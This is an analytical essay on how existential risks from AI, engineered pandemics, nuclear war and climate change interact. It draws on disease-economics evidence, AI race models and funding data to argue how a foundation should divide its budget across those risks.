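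Some defences protect against several risks. Isolated, self-sufficient shelters could keep out a pandemic and feed people when harvests fail. Food reserves could feed a much larger population. Suppose there is a 4 per cent chance of a nuclear war that causes a global famine and a 2 per cent chance of a pandemic that causes one. Either famine would have a 1 in 40 chance of leading to extinction, and a food reserve would halve that chance. The table shows how much extinction risk the reserve would remove.

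| Disasters the reserve helps with | Before nuclear risk halves | After | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war only | 0.05 points | 0.025 points | −50% |
| Pandemics only | 0.025 points | 0.025 points | almost none |
| Both | 0.075 points | 0.05 points | −33% |

A food reserve that protects against both nuclear and pandemic famine is worth more than one that protects against only one of them, and it loses a smaller share of its value when one danger recedes. But once the shared reserve exists, preventing either famine removes only half as much extinction risk as before, although it would still save as many people from the war or the disease itself.

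If the foundation that received the good news about nuclear risk includes food stores like these in its biosecurity programme, the value of the stores falls by a third, while the value of its work to prevent pandemics rises by 0.05 per cent. The programme as a whole becomes less valuable if the stores supply more than about 0.15 per cent of its benefits.

Defences against different risks overlap only partly. A six-month store of food might feed a city through a pandemic but could run out in a nuclear winter that ruined several harvests. Nick Beckstead, whom Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite, argues that new shelters would add little because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already give humanity some protection. If he is right, a new shelter has little value both before and after the news about nuclear risk.

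Food reserves and shelters would also do much less against a hostile AI. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that an adversary trying to kill everyone could anticipate the survivors' plans. The usual result for independent risks therefore roughly holds for AI risk and food reserves, so lowering AI risk makes the reserves slightly more valuable.

### Uncertainty that the risks share

Two risks can be correlated without either causing the other. For example, perhaps nobody knows whether humanity is good at controlling dangerous technology. If it is, the risks from AI and engineered pandemics are both low, and if it isn't, both are high.

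Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the world is fragile, in which case AI poses a 55 per cent risk and pandemics a 24 per cent risk. Otherwise the world is sturdy, and the risks are 5 and 1 per cent. Weighted by these chances, the average risks are 10 and 3.3 per cent, the same as Ord's estimates. The two risks are independent within each kind of world. Here are the expected outcomes across 10,000 possible versions of the century.

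| | Fragile | Sturdy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of the century | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| A pandemic would destroy the future | 240 | 90 | 330 |
| AI would also destroy it | 132 | 4.5 | 136.5 |
| Futures saved by ending pandemic risk | 108 | 85.5 | 193.5 |

Someone who used only the averages would expect AI to destroy 10 per cent of the 330 futures, leaving 297 for the pandemic programme to save. The true number is about a third lower, because AI would destroy many of the worlds that pandemics threaten anyway. Ending AI risk first would therefore make the pandemic programme 71 per cent more valuable, compared with 11 per cent if the risks were independent.

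The effect is this large only if the worlds differ enormously. If fragile and sturdy worlds are equally likely and the risks are only about three times as high in the fragile one, ending AI risk makes the pandemic programme 14 per cent more valuable. Correlation matters when a programme removes a fixed share of the risk, because the programme then removes more percentage points in the fragile world, where the other risks are also higher. It makes no difference to a programme that removes the same number of percentage points in both worlds.

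Correlation matters for existential risks because a second catastrophe has nothing left to destroy, so two catastrophes in the same fragile world do less harm than one in each of two worlds. In the example, correlation raises humanity's overall chance of survival slightly, from 87.0 to 88.1 per cent, although the average number of catastrophes stays at 0.133 per century. Correlation wouldn't matter for ordinary losses that simply add up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that dependence can change the chance of several severe losses at once without changing the expected total.

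The same example shows why good news can reduce the value of a programme. If AI risk falls because researchers find a better safety method, the pandemic programme becomes more valuable. But if the estimate of AI risk falls because evidence shows that the world is sturdy, pandemic risk is also only 1 per cent. Ending it then saves 0.95 per cent of futures instead of 1.94, so the programme loses about half its value. A funder that hears nuclear risk is lower than people thought should therefore ask whether the reason is specific to nuclear weapons or applies to dangerous technology in general.

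### Measures that lower one risk and raise another

A measure against one risk can increase another. When the risks are low, a simple test is whether the measure removes more percentage points of risk than it adds. Ord's estimates differ so much between risks that a small side effect on a large risk can cancel a great success against a small one. For example, humanity would be no safer if a scheme ended all the existential risk from climate change, which he puts at 0.1 per cent, but a quarrel over who controlled the scheme raised AI risk from 10 to 10.1 per cent.

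Cremer and Kemp use the term *response risk* for the danger that a remedy does harm. Climate scientists already include it in their risk assessments, and Cremer and Kemp complain that existential risk researchers often leave it out.

One example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. It would mask the warming without removing the carbon dioxide that causes it. If a nuclear war, volcanic eruption or solar flare stopped the programme for long enough, the masked warming would arrive very quickly. Suppose the programme does 10 units of good if it keeps running and 30 units of harm if a disaster stops it. With a 20 per cent chance of such a disaster, its expected value is 8 − 6, or 2 units. If the chance falls to 10 per cent, its expected value triples to 9 − 3, or 6 units. Its expected value is negative if the chance exceeds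 25 per cent.

Peace and solar geoengineering are strong complements in this example because people who survived a nuclear war would also have to face the sudden warming. If the war caused extinction, the warming would make no difference. A government that starts such a programme makes it more important to prevent nuclear war for as long as the programme lasts.

Nuclear power can replace coal and gas, but a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for weapons. Ord gives nuclear war and climate change the same direct existential risk, so on those figures a reactor programme helps if it reduces climate risk by a larger percentage than it increases nuclear risk. His estimates for risk factors are less favourable to reactors. He attributes about 1.7 percentage points of existential risk to great-power war and between 0.1 and 1 to climate change. If reactors made great-power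 war 1 per cent more likely, they would have to reduce the effect of climate change by between 2 and 17 per cent to compensate. But the spread of weapons to smaller countries need not make great-power war more likely, and a country that imports its reactor fuel does not need an enrichment plant.

Biodefence has the same problem when researchers make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Ord reports that credible investigations divide about evenly on whether Covid escaped from a laboratory. On his figures, such research would do more harm than good if it raised the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics by more than about 0.3 per cent of its current level, even if it eliminated the risk from natural ones. It might also help against engineered pathogens, but that benefit would have to outweigh the chance of an escape and the knowledge the research gives attackers.

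Other kinds of biodefence avoid this trade-off. Ord favours cleaner indoor air, germicidal ultraviolet light, and metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and can detect an unknown pathogen. These methods work against natural and engineered diseases, and research on them gives attackers little help. They would also protect people from a pathogen designed by an AI system, so they partly substitute for AI safety work that aims to prevent such an attack.

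Cremer and Kemp are especially worried about measures that increase the power of governments. The threat of nuclear war helped to justify giving the American president sole authority to launch a nuclear attack, and it made the armed forces far more secretive. They fear that existential risk could justify mass surveillance or pre-emptive strikes in the same way. They cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died when executives used more emergency powers, after allowing for the disaster's size and severity. This is a correlation, and governments that rely on emergency powers may differ in other ways, but it is evidence against the assumption that such powers make people safer.

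They would rather ban some dangerous technologies than try to develop protective ones first, and they want citizens' assemblies to judge the risks of each response. They cite the 1976 convention on environmental modification, which seems to have curtailed research on using the weather as a weapon, as evidence that bans can work. Governments and companies stand to gain far more from AI than they did from weather weapons, so a ban on AI would be much harder to agree on and enforce. If only the more careful countries obeyed it, the less careful ones could end up leading AI development.

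## How governments, funders and the public respond

Most of the results so far hold everyone else's effort fixed. But when one risk falls, people may change what they do about the others, and even a small reaction can affect the value of work on those risks more than the fall itself does. On Ord's figures, halving nuclear risk makes biosecurity work 0.05 per cent more valuable if nobody reacts. If people's reactions changed the value of that work by 1 per cent, that effect would be 20 times as large.

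Nobody has measured how governments, funders or the public respond when one existential risk is reduced. The closest case with data is disease, where economists have studied what people do about other illnesses when one becomes less of a threat.

### Nobody dies twice

Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999), in *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks*, argue that a programme against one disease can lead people to protect themselves better against others. Suppose a woman would certainly die of one disease at 50 and of another at 70. If she pays to delay the second, she wastes her money, because she will already be dead. But if a public programme delays the first disease until she is 80, the second is the one that will kill her, and every year she delays it (up to 80) is a year of life. Her age at death is the smallest of the ages at which each disease would kill her:

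$$T=\min(T_1,T_2,\dots,T_n)$$

She should therefore spend her money to make these ages equal, and spend more on the other diseases once a public programme has dealt with one. An evaluation that counted only deaths from the targeted disease would underestimate how many lives the programme saved.

Chang (2002), in *A Theory of Health Investment Under Competing Mortality Risks*, accepts this reasoning when people know when each disease would strike, but shows that it doesn't hold when lifetimes are uncertain. If disease *i* kills at a constant annual rate $\lambda_i$, life expectancy is $1/\sum\lambda_i$. With rates of 2 and 1 per cent, that is about 33 years. Halving the smaller rate adds about 7 years even though the larger risk remains, so there is no general reason to equalise the risks. But if the larger rate has already fallen to 1 per cent, halving the other adds about 17 years, so the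 two kinds of prevention still complement each other in lengthening life.

Longer life isn't the only thing people want, and money spent on prevention isn't available for anything else. In Chang's model, a person's welfare *V* depends on the wealth *W* left after paying for care and on life expectancy τ. Let $p_i$ be the price of care against disease *i*, and let the other subscripts stand for derivatives. Buying more care against one disease makes care against another more attractive if

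$$V_{WW}p_ip_j-V_{W\tau}(p_i\tau_j+p_j\tau_i)+V_{\tau\tau}\tau_i\tau_j+V_\tau\tau_{ij}>0$$

The first three terms are negative because care leaves people poorer, a longer life needs more money, and each additional year adds less to welfare than the one before. Only the last term, the complementarity in lengthening life, can be positive. If it outweighs the others for every pair of diseases, cheaper care against one disease makes people buy more care against all of them. If it doesn't, they may buy less care against some diseases, in which case the investments are substitutes.

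In one special case, each disease's annual rate is inversely proportional to the care a person buys against it. Under the best plan, the person then spends on each disease in proportion to the risk that remains from it. Suppose two diseases are equally dangerous and equally expensive to prevent, and a subsidy cuts the price of care against one by three-quarters. With the simple welfare function that Chang uses as an illustration, total health spending stays the same, but the other disease's share rises from a half to two-thirds, so spending on the disease the subsidy doesn't cover rises by a third.

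Part of that rise occurs because the subsidy makes people better off. Without that gain, they would spend more on the other disease only if their relative risk aversion were below one half. Whether the effect is positive or negative again depends on the curvature of welfare, as it did for catastrophes that leave survivors.

### Evidence from tetanus and malaria

Dow and colleagues tested their argument on the United Nations' Expanded Programme on Immunization. Vaccinating a pregnant woman against tetanus protects her baby from the disease after birth, but has no direct effect on the baby's weight. *The Production of Child Health in Kenya* (Mwabu, 2008) reports that Dow and colleagues nevertheless found a strong effect on birth weight in surveys from Malawi, Tanzania, Zambia and Zimbabwe. They argue that a mother whose baby is more likely to survive has more reason to look after her own health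 during pregnancy. An earlier version of their paper, *Health investment complementarities under competing risks* (Dow, Philipson and colleagues, 1997), describes such causes of death as linked by behaviour rather than biology.

Mwabu found a similar association in a 1994 Kenyan survey, but only 54 per cent of the children in the sample had a recorded birth weight. Three-quarters of those born in clinics had one, compared with 17 per cent of those born at home. Mwabu corrects for this statistically. The harder problem is that researchers can't tell from a mother's vaccination and her child's birth weight what she did in between. A referee pointed out that if vaccination works only by changing her behaviour, its apparent effect should disappear once researchers account for that behaviour, but Mwabu's data did not allow that check.

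Rossi and Villar (2020), in *Private health investments under competing risks*, call the tetanus evidence "only suggestive" because vaccination campaigns may have included other help for mothers. They study what parents spent on their children's health in Senegal, where a large campaign against malaria began in 2009. The campaign distributed more than 6 million bednets between 2008 and 2010. Pregnant women and mothers of young children paid no more than 1 euro per net, compared with a market price of 10 to 12 euros. Public clinics also made malaria treatment free in 2010.

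Their survey covered households in 2006–07 and again in 2011. In areas with a lot of malaria, average annual health spending per child tripled from 1,720 to 5,215 CFA francs, or from about 2.60 to 8 euros. In areas with little malaria, spending started at 7,335 francs and did not change significantly. The share of households that spent nothing fell by 17.7 percentage points in the high-malaria areas and 4.7 points in the low-malaria areas.

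Part of the difference arose because the survey included different households in the two years. When Rossi and Villar compare the same mothers over time, the relative rise in average spending is no longer statistically significant unless they leave out the top 1 per cent of spenders. The result for whether households spent anything at all is more robust. The share of households that started spending was about 9 percentage points higher in areas with above-average malaria than in other areas.

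Separate surveys suggest that the change extended to other diseases. In 2005, parents in malarious areas were less likely than parents elsewhere to seek treatment for a child with diarrhoea, which bednets don't prevent. By 2010 this gap had disappeared. The estimate is statistically weak in the main specification, but Rossi and Villar find a similar pattern in Kenya and Rwanda. Spending on adults, who rarely die of malaria, rose no faster in malarious areas, so a general improvement in local health care is a less likely explanation. The data can't rule out that free malaria treatment brought parents into clinics, where they also learned to treat diarrhoea.

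A small experiment by Pascaline Dupas in Kenya, which Rossi and Villar also describe, found that subsidised bednets had no significant effect on what people would pay for chlorine to purify their water. The estimated effect was positive and large, but too imprecise to support a firm conclusion. Overall, the evidence for the complementarity that Dow and colleagues describe is fairly good for poor families facing a dominant disease, but limited elsewhere.

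### From families to states

The argument that nobody dies twice also applies to human extinction, but the response would probably be much smaller. Malaria caused 17 per cent of deaths among children under five in sub-Saharan Africa in 2000, and about a quarter of those after the first weeks of life. On Ord's figures, nuclear war accounts for less than 1 per cent of existential risk, so a government that valued survival as these parents did would hardly react if nuclear risk halved.

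Governments also have weaker incentives than parents. Parents receive most of the benefit when they protect their own child, while a state that prevents a global catastrophe mainly protects foreigners and people not yet born. Parents can also see that fewer children are dying, as in Senegal, where child mortality fell by 40 per cent between 2005 and 2010. Nobody can observe extinctions becoming less frequent, so a government would have to respond to an expert estimate that other experts dispute.

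The analogy seems strongest for people who have given up. Rossi and Villar's clearest result concerns families that had spent nothing, and they suggest that treating other diseases wasn't worthwhile while these families couldn't afford to fight malaria. Few governments think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity within a decade, but a person who does might likewise see little point in working on climate change, and might start if the danger from AI receded.

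### When safety makes people bolder

People sometimes respond to a lower risk by taking less care, which economists call *risk compensation*. Rossi and Villar cite a study by Daniel Bennett in which piped water led households in the Philippines to neglect sanitation. They also cite the opposite result from Eritrea, where families were more likely to buy a bednet if health workers had sprayed their home against mosquitoes.

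Risk compensation matters for AI because developers choose how fast to go. Suppose the chance of disaster is $r=zx$, where *x* is a developer's speed and *z* is the danger per unit of speed. Better safety knowledge lowers *z*. If the developer goes ε per cent faster whenever *z* falls by 1 per cent, then

$$\%\text{ change in }r\approx\varepsilon-1$$

An ε of 0.5 cancels half the benefit of the research. If ε is above 1, the research makes a disaster more likely.

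A developer can compensate completely for a safety improvement, with ε equal to 1, without being reckless. Suppose a developer working at speed *x* faces a disaster risk of *zx*, and gains $x^{1/9}$ if there is no disaster and nothing if there is. It maximises $(1-zx)x^{1/9}$, so its best speed is 0.1/*z* and the risk is always 10 per cent. If a discovery halves *z*, the developer goes twice as fast, so society gets the technology sooner but is no safer.

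Safety knowledge can increase the risk of disaster when fear was all that kept competitors from racing. Suppose each of two rivals gains 5 from racing and would lose 100 in a disaster. Each will race only if the chance of disaster is below 5 per cent, so neither races when the risk is 8 per cent. If research halves that risk to 4 per cent, both race, and the actual risk rises from zero to 4 per cent. If the rest of the world would also lose 800 in the disaster, the total expected loss is 40, while the rivals together gain at most 10. Further research that lowers the risk to 2 per cent does help, because the rivals are already racing.

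*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a related result from a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026). In the model, two firms choose how fast to approach a rising safety threshold, and a disaster would hit both. They can keep racing forever only if the risk is low. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities.

How states respond depends on how hostile they are to each other and how far apart they are in capability. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models rival states that each decide whether to deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state waits unless it catches up. If hostility is high and the lagging state is capable, it may deploy without catching up. Research that makes a weak state more capable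 could therefore be dangerous even if it also improves safety.

Some experimental evidence suggests that developers' positions in a race affect how safely they act. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a two-player race in which they chose between safe and unsafe development, and varied the maximum risk they faced across three treatments. Falling behind drove players to choose unsafe development. If real developers behave similarly, narrowing the gap between them might affect safety as much as telling them about the danger. But the players couldn't lose a company or a country, and they didn't have boards, regulators or allies.

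Competitors can sometimes avoid a race by trading knowledge for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the laggard promises not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This resembles the bargain under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons but kept access to civilian nuclear technology. When technological leadership is very valuable, the deal can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too wide nor too narrow. A funder of AI safety should therefore consider which knowledge gets shared and with whom, as well as how much safer that knowledge makes each system.

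Reducing other existential risks can make rivals racing to build AI more careful, because humanity becomes more likely to reach the future that an AI catastrophe would destroy. Suppose racing brings an immediate gain of 5 but risks the loss of a long future worth 100 if humanity reaches it. If the chance of surviving every other danger is 50 per cent, the rivals race whenever the AI risk is below 10 per cent. If that chance is 90 per cent, they race only when the AI risk is below about 5.6 per cent, so a risk of 8 per cent would now deter them. Reducing nuclear risk from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent would barely change that threshold.

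### Where the money goes

The foundation that received the good news about nuclear war also has to predict what other funders will do. With logarithmic returns, a 1 per cent larger budget makes the next dollar about 1 per cent less useful, so a small amount of new money is enough to cancel the complementarity between independent risks. In the earlier example, the world spends a billion dollars a year on preventing engineered pandemics, and halving nuclear risk makes the next dollar of that spending 0.05 per cent more valuable. An extra $500,000 would cancel that gain, and about $110 million would cancel the 11 per cent gain from eliminating AI risk.

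Money released from nuclear work needn't go to pandemics or AI. A finance ministry might use it to cut taxes, and a foundation might move to education. Donors who had supported both nuclear and biological security because they feared catastrophe in general might even give less to both. With less funding, biosecurity would achieve less overall, but the next dollar given to it would do more good.

Work on one risk can draw staff as well as money away from another, and specialists are harder to replace than money. Rossi and Villar describe a long-standing worry that programmes against a single disease take resources away from the rest of a health system. The same could happen if AI safety organisations expanded suddenly and hired the best people from biosecurity, and a funder that tracked only budgets would miss it.

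### Is there a fixed amount of worry?

Psychologists have proposed that people have a *finite pool of worry*, so that growing concern about one danger reduces concern about others. If so, good news about nuclear war might lead people to worry somewhat more about pandemics, and alarming news about AI might lead them to worry less about pandemics.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a demanding natural test of whether worry about one danger reduces worry about another, because few dangers have ever taken up as much attention as it did in early 2020. In *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little evidence that concern about climate change had fallen, and the respondents considered it a bigger threat than COVID-19. But climate concern might have been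 higher without the pandemic, and nobody can observe whether it would have been.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about immediate harms, which worried participants more than catastrophe did. This counts against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from problems such as bias and misinformation.

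Both studies measure what people say in a survey, where they can express worry about one risk without giving up anything else. A parliament has a limited number of sitting days, a newspaper has one front page, and a minister can attend only so many meetings. Risks could therefore compete strongly for government attention even if they compete only weakly for people's concern. The experiments also compare two kinds of harm from the same technology, so reading about one may remind people of the other, a connection that nuclear war and pandemics don't have.

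If people don't have a fixed amount of worry, becoming less afraid of nuclear war wouldn't automatically make them more concerned about engineered pandemics. Biosecurity advocates would have to win any new attention themselves.

### Can one success make the next easier?

Dealing with one risk may leave behind trained people, procedures and trust that help with another. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, for example, countries agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the parties amended the same treaty to phase those down too. They already had regular meetings, reporting rules and a fund to help poorer countries pay.

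This success covered only a narrow part of the climate problem. Fairly few companies made the chemicals, and they could sell substitutes. Carbon dioxide comes from almost every part of the economy, and the ozone treaty hasn't made it easy to control. Countries probably also reach the easiest agreements first, which makes early success a poor guide to later negotiations.

Arms control offers mixed evidence on whether work to reduce one risk helps to reduce another. An American programme that began by securing and dismantling Soviet nuclear weapons later helped to secure laboratories that held dangerous pathogens, so some expertise transferred. But the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which followed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by four years, has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining it. It is also unclear whether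 the nuclear treaty helped bring about the biological one, because better relations between the great powers may have produced both.

KFF's *Assessing PEPFAR's Impact* reports that PEPFAR, the American programme against HIV abroad, was associated with large falls in deaths from all causes in the countries it supported. KFF thinks a benefit beyond HIV is plausible because the programme spends more than a billion dollars a year on strengthening health systems, including staff and laboratories. The supported countries were not chosen at random, so the association may overstate the effect. The association also reflects deliberate spending on shared capacity, which a treaty that only bans a weapon might not provide.

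There are too few cases to estimate how often such benefits occur for existential risks, but they could matter even if they were rare. If experience with nuclear inspections raised tractability from 0.10 to 0.11, as imagined earlier, the value of the foundation's biosecurity programme would rise 200 times as much as it would from halving nuclear risk. Even a 1 in 50 chance of that benefit would be worth four times as much to the programme as the fall in nuclear risk.

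## Dividing effort among climate, nuclear, biological and AI risk

On Ord's estimates, a funder that controlled all the money in the four fields and cared only about existential risk would give about three-quarters of it to AI, nearly a quarter to engineered pandemics, and less than 1 per cent each to nuclear war and climate change. A donor with a thousand dollars has a different problem, because others have already allocated almost all the money in different proportions.

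### What people spend now

Climate change receives by far the most money of the four risks, though hardly anyone spends it to prevent extinction. Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026*, count about $2.0 trillion of climate finance in 2024 and estimate $2.06 trillion for 2025. Their total covers the full cost of public and private investment in anything low-carbon or climate-resilient, including a family's electric car or a solar farm built because it was the cheapest source of electricity. Households alone account for $332 billion.

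Charitable giving is a better guide to what people spend specifically to limit warming. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates climate giving at between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion in 2024, about 2.1 per cent of all philanthropy worldwide. Foundations supplied $6 billion of that, according to Helen Mountford in the Packard Foundation's *In Conversation Nancy Lindborg and Helen Mountford*, and early signs suggest giving held up in 2025. Most of this money isn't for extreme warming either.

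Nuclear philanthropy is hundreds of times smaller than climate philanthropy. Annual nuclear funding recorded in a database of peace and security grants fell from $83.7 million in 2018 to $27.2 million in 2021, according to the forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*. The MacArthur Foundation, a major funder, gave roughly $100 million between 2015 and 2020, then left the field after a final $30 million, according to its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis*. A group of funders has since replaced part of that funding, starting with up to $10.2 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025).

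These nuclear figures leave out what governments spend on arms control, inspections and safeguards. They also leave out the $119 billion that the nuclear powers spent on the weapons themselves in 2025, according to Common Dreams' *The Rulers of the Nuclear Powers Are Slow Learners*. Few people would count that as spending to reduce nuclear risk, although someone who trusts deterrence might count part of it.

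Governments spend much more on biosecurity than philanthropists do. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, report that the United States spent about $3 billion in 2019, much of it ill-suited to the most extreme threats. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest AI safety funder, also made biosecurity grants of $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

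Giving to AI safety has also grown quickly. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and training people for the field, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists several other funders, including the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic, which plans to give up to $100 million this year across its causes. Adding these totals could count some money twice, because some funders give through one another. The totals also exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

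Older spending figures are out of date. Shulman and Thornley estimated total spending on reducing catastrophic AI risk at less than $100 million a year. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

### One allocation from start to finish

With constant tractability, the best way to divide a budget is to fund each risk in proportion to its tractability times its odds. If the four risks are equally tractable, and Ord's probabilities are the risks that remain after the funder divides the budget this way, each risk's share is its odds divided by 0.1476, the sum of all four odds.

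| Risk | Probability | Odds | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.1111 | 75.3% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.0345 | 23.4% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.0010 | 0.7% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | 0.0010 | 0.7% |

Out of $100 million, nuclear and climate work would each get about $680,000. Very little of this split comes from the interaction between independent risks. A funder that ignored the interaction and used probabilities rather than odds would give AI 73.9 per cent of the money instead of 75.3 per cent.

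Treating Ord's figures as the risks that would remain under the best division of spending is a simplification, because actual spending is divided differently. The resulting error is small when tractability is low, because spending then has little effect on risk. At a tractability of 0.1, for example, doubling a field's funding removes only 7 per cent of its risk.

The probabilities matter far more. Ord says each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, a range that *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* finds surprisingly narrow for this subject. Even within that range, AI and pandemics would swap shares if AI risk were 3.3 per cent and pandemic risk 10 per cent. Nuclear war can't overtake pandemics, because three times 0.1 per cent is well below a third of 3.3 per cent.

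The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps Ord's figures for everything else.

| Assumption | AI | Pandemics | Nuclear | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk is 50% | 96.5% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| AI risk is 1% | 22% | 74% | 2% | 2% |
| Catastrophes that kill 5 billion people (AI 10%, nuclear 5%, pandemics 3%) | 57% | 16% | 27% | 0.5% |
| Pandemic work is three times as tractable | 51% | 48% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
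| Nuclear work is ten times as tractable | 71% | 22% | 6% | 0.6% |

The third row uses figures from Shulman and Thornley, who define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Nuclear war ranks above pandemics in this row because Ord thinks a full-scale nuclear war is about 50 times as likely as one that permanently destroys humanity's prospects. Shulman and Thornley give no comparable figure for climate change, so the row keeps Ord's estimate of existential risk, which probably makes the climate share too low. The rule is only approximate here because survivors of such a catastrophe would still have more to lose.

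That new ranking is fragile. Shulman and Thornley themselves put the risk of nuclear war nearer 3 per cent, which would tie it with pandemics. They also point out that the 3 per cent for pandemics is too low for this purpose, because Ord's estimate leaves out pandemics that would kill billions without being existential. Still, the row does show that nuclear work deserves a much larger share of effort from somebody who cares mainly about people alive today.

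Differences in tractability could plausibly reverse the order of the top two risks, AI and pandemics. Pandemic work would match AI work if it were 3.2 times as tractable, which is well within the factor of about ten that Cotton-Barratt considers normal. Nuclear work would match pandemic work only if it were 34 times as tractable.

### Credit for indirect effects

So far, nuclear and climate work have earned credit only for the catastrophes they prevent directly. They may also lower AI and pandemic risk. Let $o_i$ be the odds of risk *i*, and let $\varphi_{ij}$ be the percentage of risk *j* that disappears for every 1 per cent of risk *i* that the work removes. The rule becomes

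$$x_i\;\propto\;e_i\left(o_i+\sum_{j\neq i}\varphi_{ij}\,o_j\right)$$

Because AI and pandemic catastrophes are much more likely than nuclear catastrophe, the indirect effect of nuclear work can exceed its direct effect even when $\varphi$ is small. Ord guesses that ruling out war between great powers would remove about a tenth of all existential risk. If nuclear work reduces that kind of war, $\varphi$ is about 0.1 for both AI and pandemics. Removing 1 per cent of nuclear risk then reduces existential risk by 0.001 percentage points directly and about 0.013 points indirectly.

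Ord guesses that climate change adds at most 1 percentage point to total existential risk. Subtracting the 0.1 points of direct risk leaves 0.9 points, and dividing that by the 13.3 points of AI and pandemic risk gives a $\varphi$ of at most about 0.07. With both figures, the rule gives 65 per cent of the budget to AI, 20 to pandemics, 9 to nuclear war and 6 to climate change. The nuclear share is 13 times as large as before, but the ranking of the four risks is the same.

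The thresholds that the indirect effect would have to reach to change the order are the same for nuclear and climate work, because Ord gives those two risks the same probability.

| Risks the work also lowers | φ needed to overtake pandemics | φ needed to overtake AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Pandemics only | 0.97 | 3.2 |
| Both, by the same percentage | 0.23 | 0.76 |

Nuclear work would rank above pandemic work only if its effect on AI and pandemic risk were more than twice what Ord's guess implies. This is possible, since that guess could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. It is much less plausible that nuclear work would rank above AI work, because three-quarters of AI and pandemic risk would have to depend on whatever the nuclear programme was changing.

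The credit for indirect effects also depends on the type of nuclear work. Better safeguards against accidental launch might reduce nuclear risk without easing rivalry, in which case most of that credit would disappear. A fair comparison also has to count biosecurity's indirect effects. If $\varphi$ from pandemic work to AI risk were 0.1, because an AI system might use an engineered pathogen as a weapon, the 0.23 in the table would rise to 0.31.

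### How the four risks bear on each other

A fall in nuclear or climate risk affects the value of work on AI and pandemics through the same links. The table shows the most likely direction of the effect for programmes that remove a fixed share of the second risk.

| Risk that falls | Work on | Likely change in its value | Dominant mechanism | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | Pandemics | Slightly lower | Governments under less strain cooperate better on disease | Weak: expert guesses, with doubts about any large effect from extra disease |
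| Climate | AI | Slightly lower, or unchanged if AI arrives soon | Less strain leaves more room for agreements on AI | Very weak: a plausible story without data |
| Nuclear | Pandemics | Lower | Fewer wars that would leave survivors exposed to disease | Weak: a clear mechanism of unknown size |
| Nuclear | AI | Lower | Less rivalry means less pressure to race | Moderate that rivalry shapes AI policy, weak on how much risk it adds |

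All four signs are negative, but they would all be slightly positive if the risks were independent. The effect on AI work could still be slightly positive if nuclear risk fell only because engineers had made false alarms less likely, since that would not change the rivalry.

For the foundation that funds only AI safety and biosecurity, better relations between great powers therefore probably make parts of both programmes a little less valuable, though inspections of AI laboratories may be an exception.

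### Where people come down

Many funders concerned with existential risk concentrate on AI and pandemics. Coefficient Giving gave AI safety 5.4 times as much as biosecurity in 2025, whereas the rule recommends 3.2 times as much using Ord's figures. An AI risk of 16 per cent would justify the higher ratio, as would AI work that was 1.7 times as tractable. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about 86 per cent to AI and 7 per cent to biosecurity. This split is rough because it comes from sorting 89 organisations by their website descriptions.

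Such ratios make more sense given that governments already spend billions on biosecurity. A philanthropist who wanted the world's total spending to match the rule would give AI more than its ideal share. The two fields also overlap. One reason *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity* gives for the grants is that AI could lower the barriers to making new biological weapons.

Another view gives more weight to nuclear and climate work because nuclear war and climate change are risk factors for other existential catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley note that a nuclear war could leave humanity more vulnerable to such catastrophes and could damage the character of the societies that shape the future. They add that climate change might drive people to try risky technological fixes. Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* supports research on how AI affects nuclear stability and unofficial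 talks between major powers. This view, combined with the figures above, can justify spending about a tenth of the budget on nuclear work, and more if rivalry drives more than a tenth of AI risk. The case for climate work is weaker because its guessed effect is smaller and the damage may come after advanced AI.

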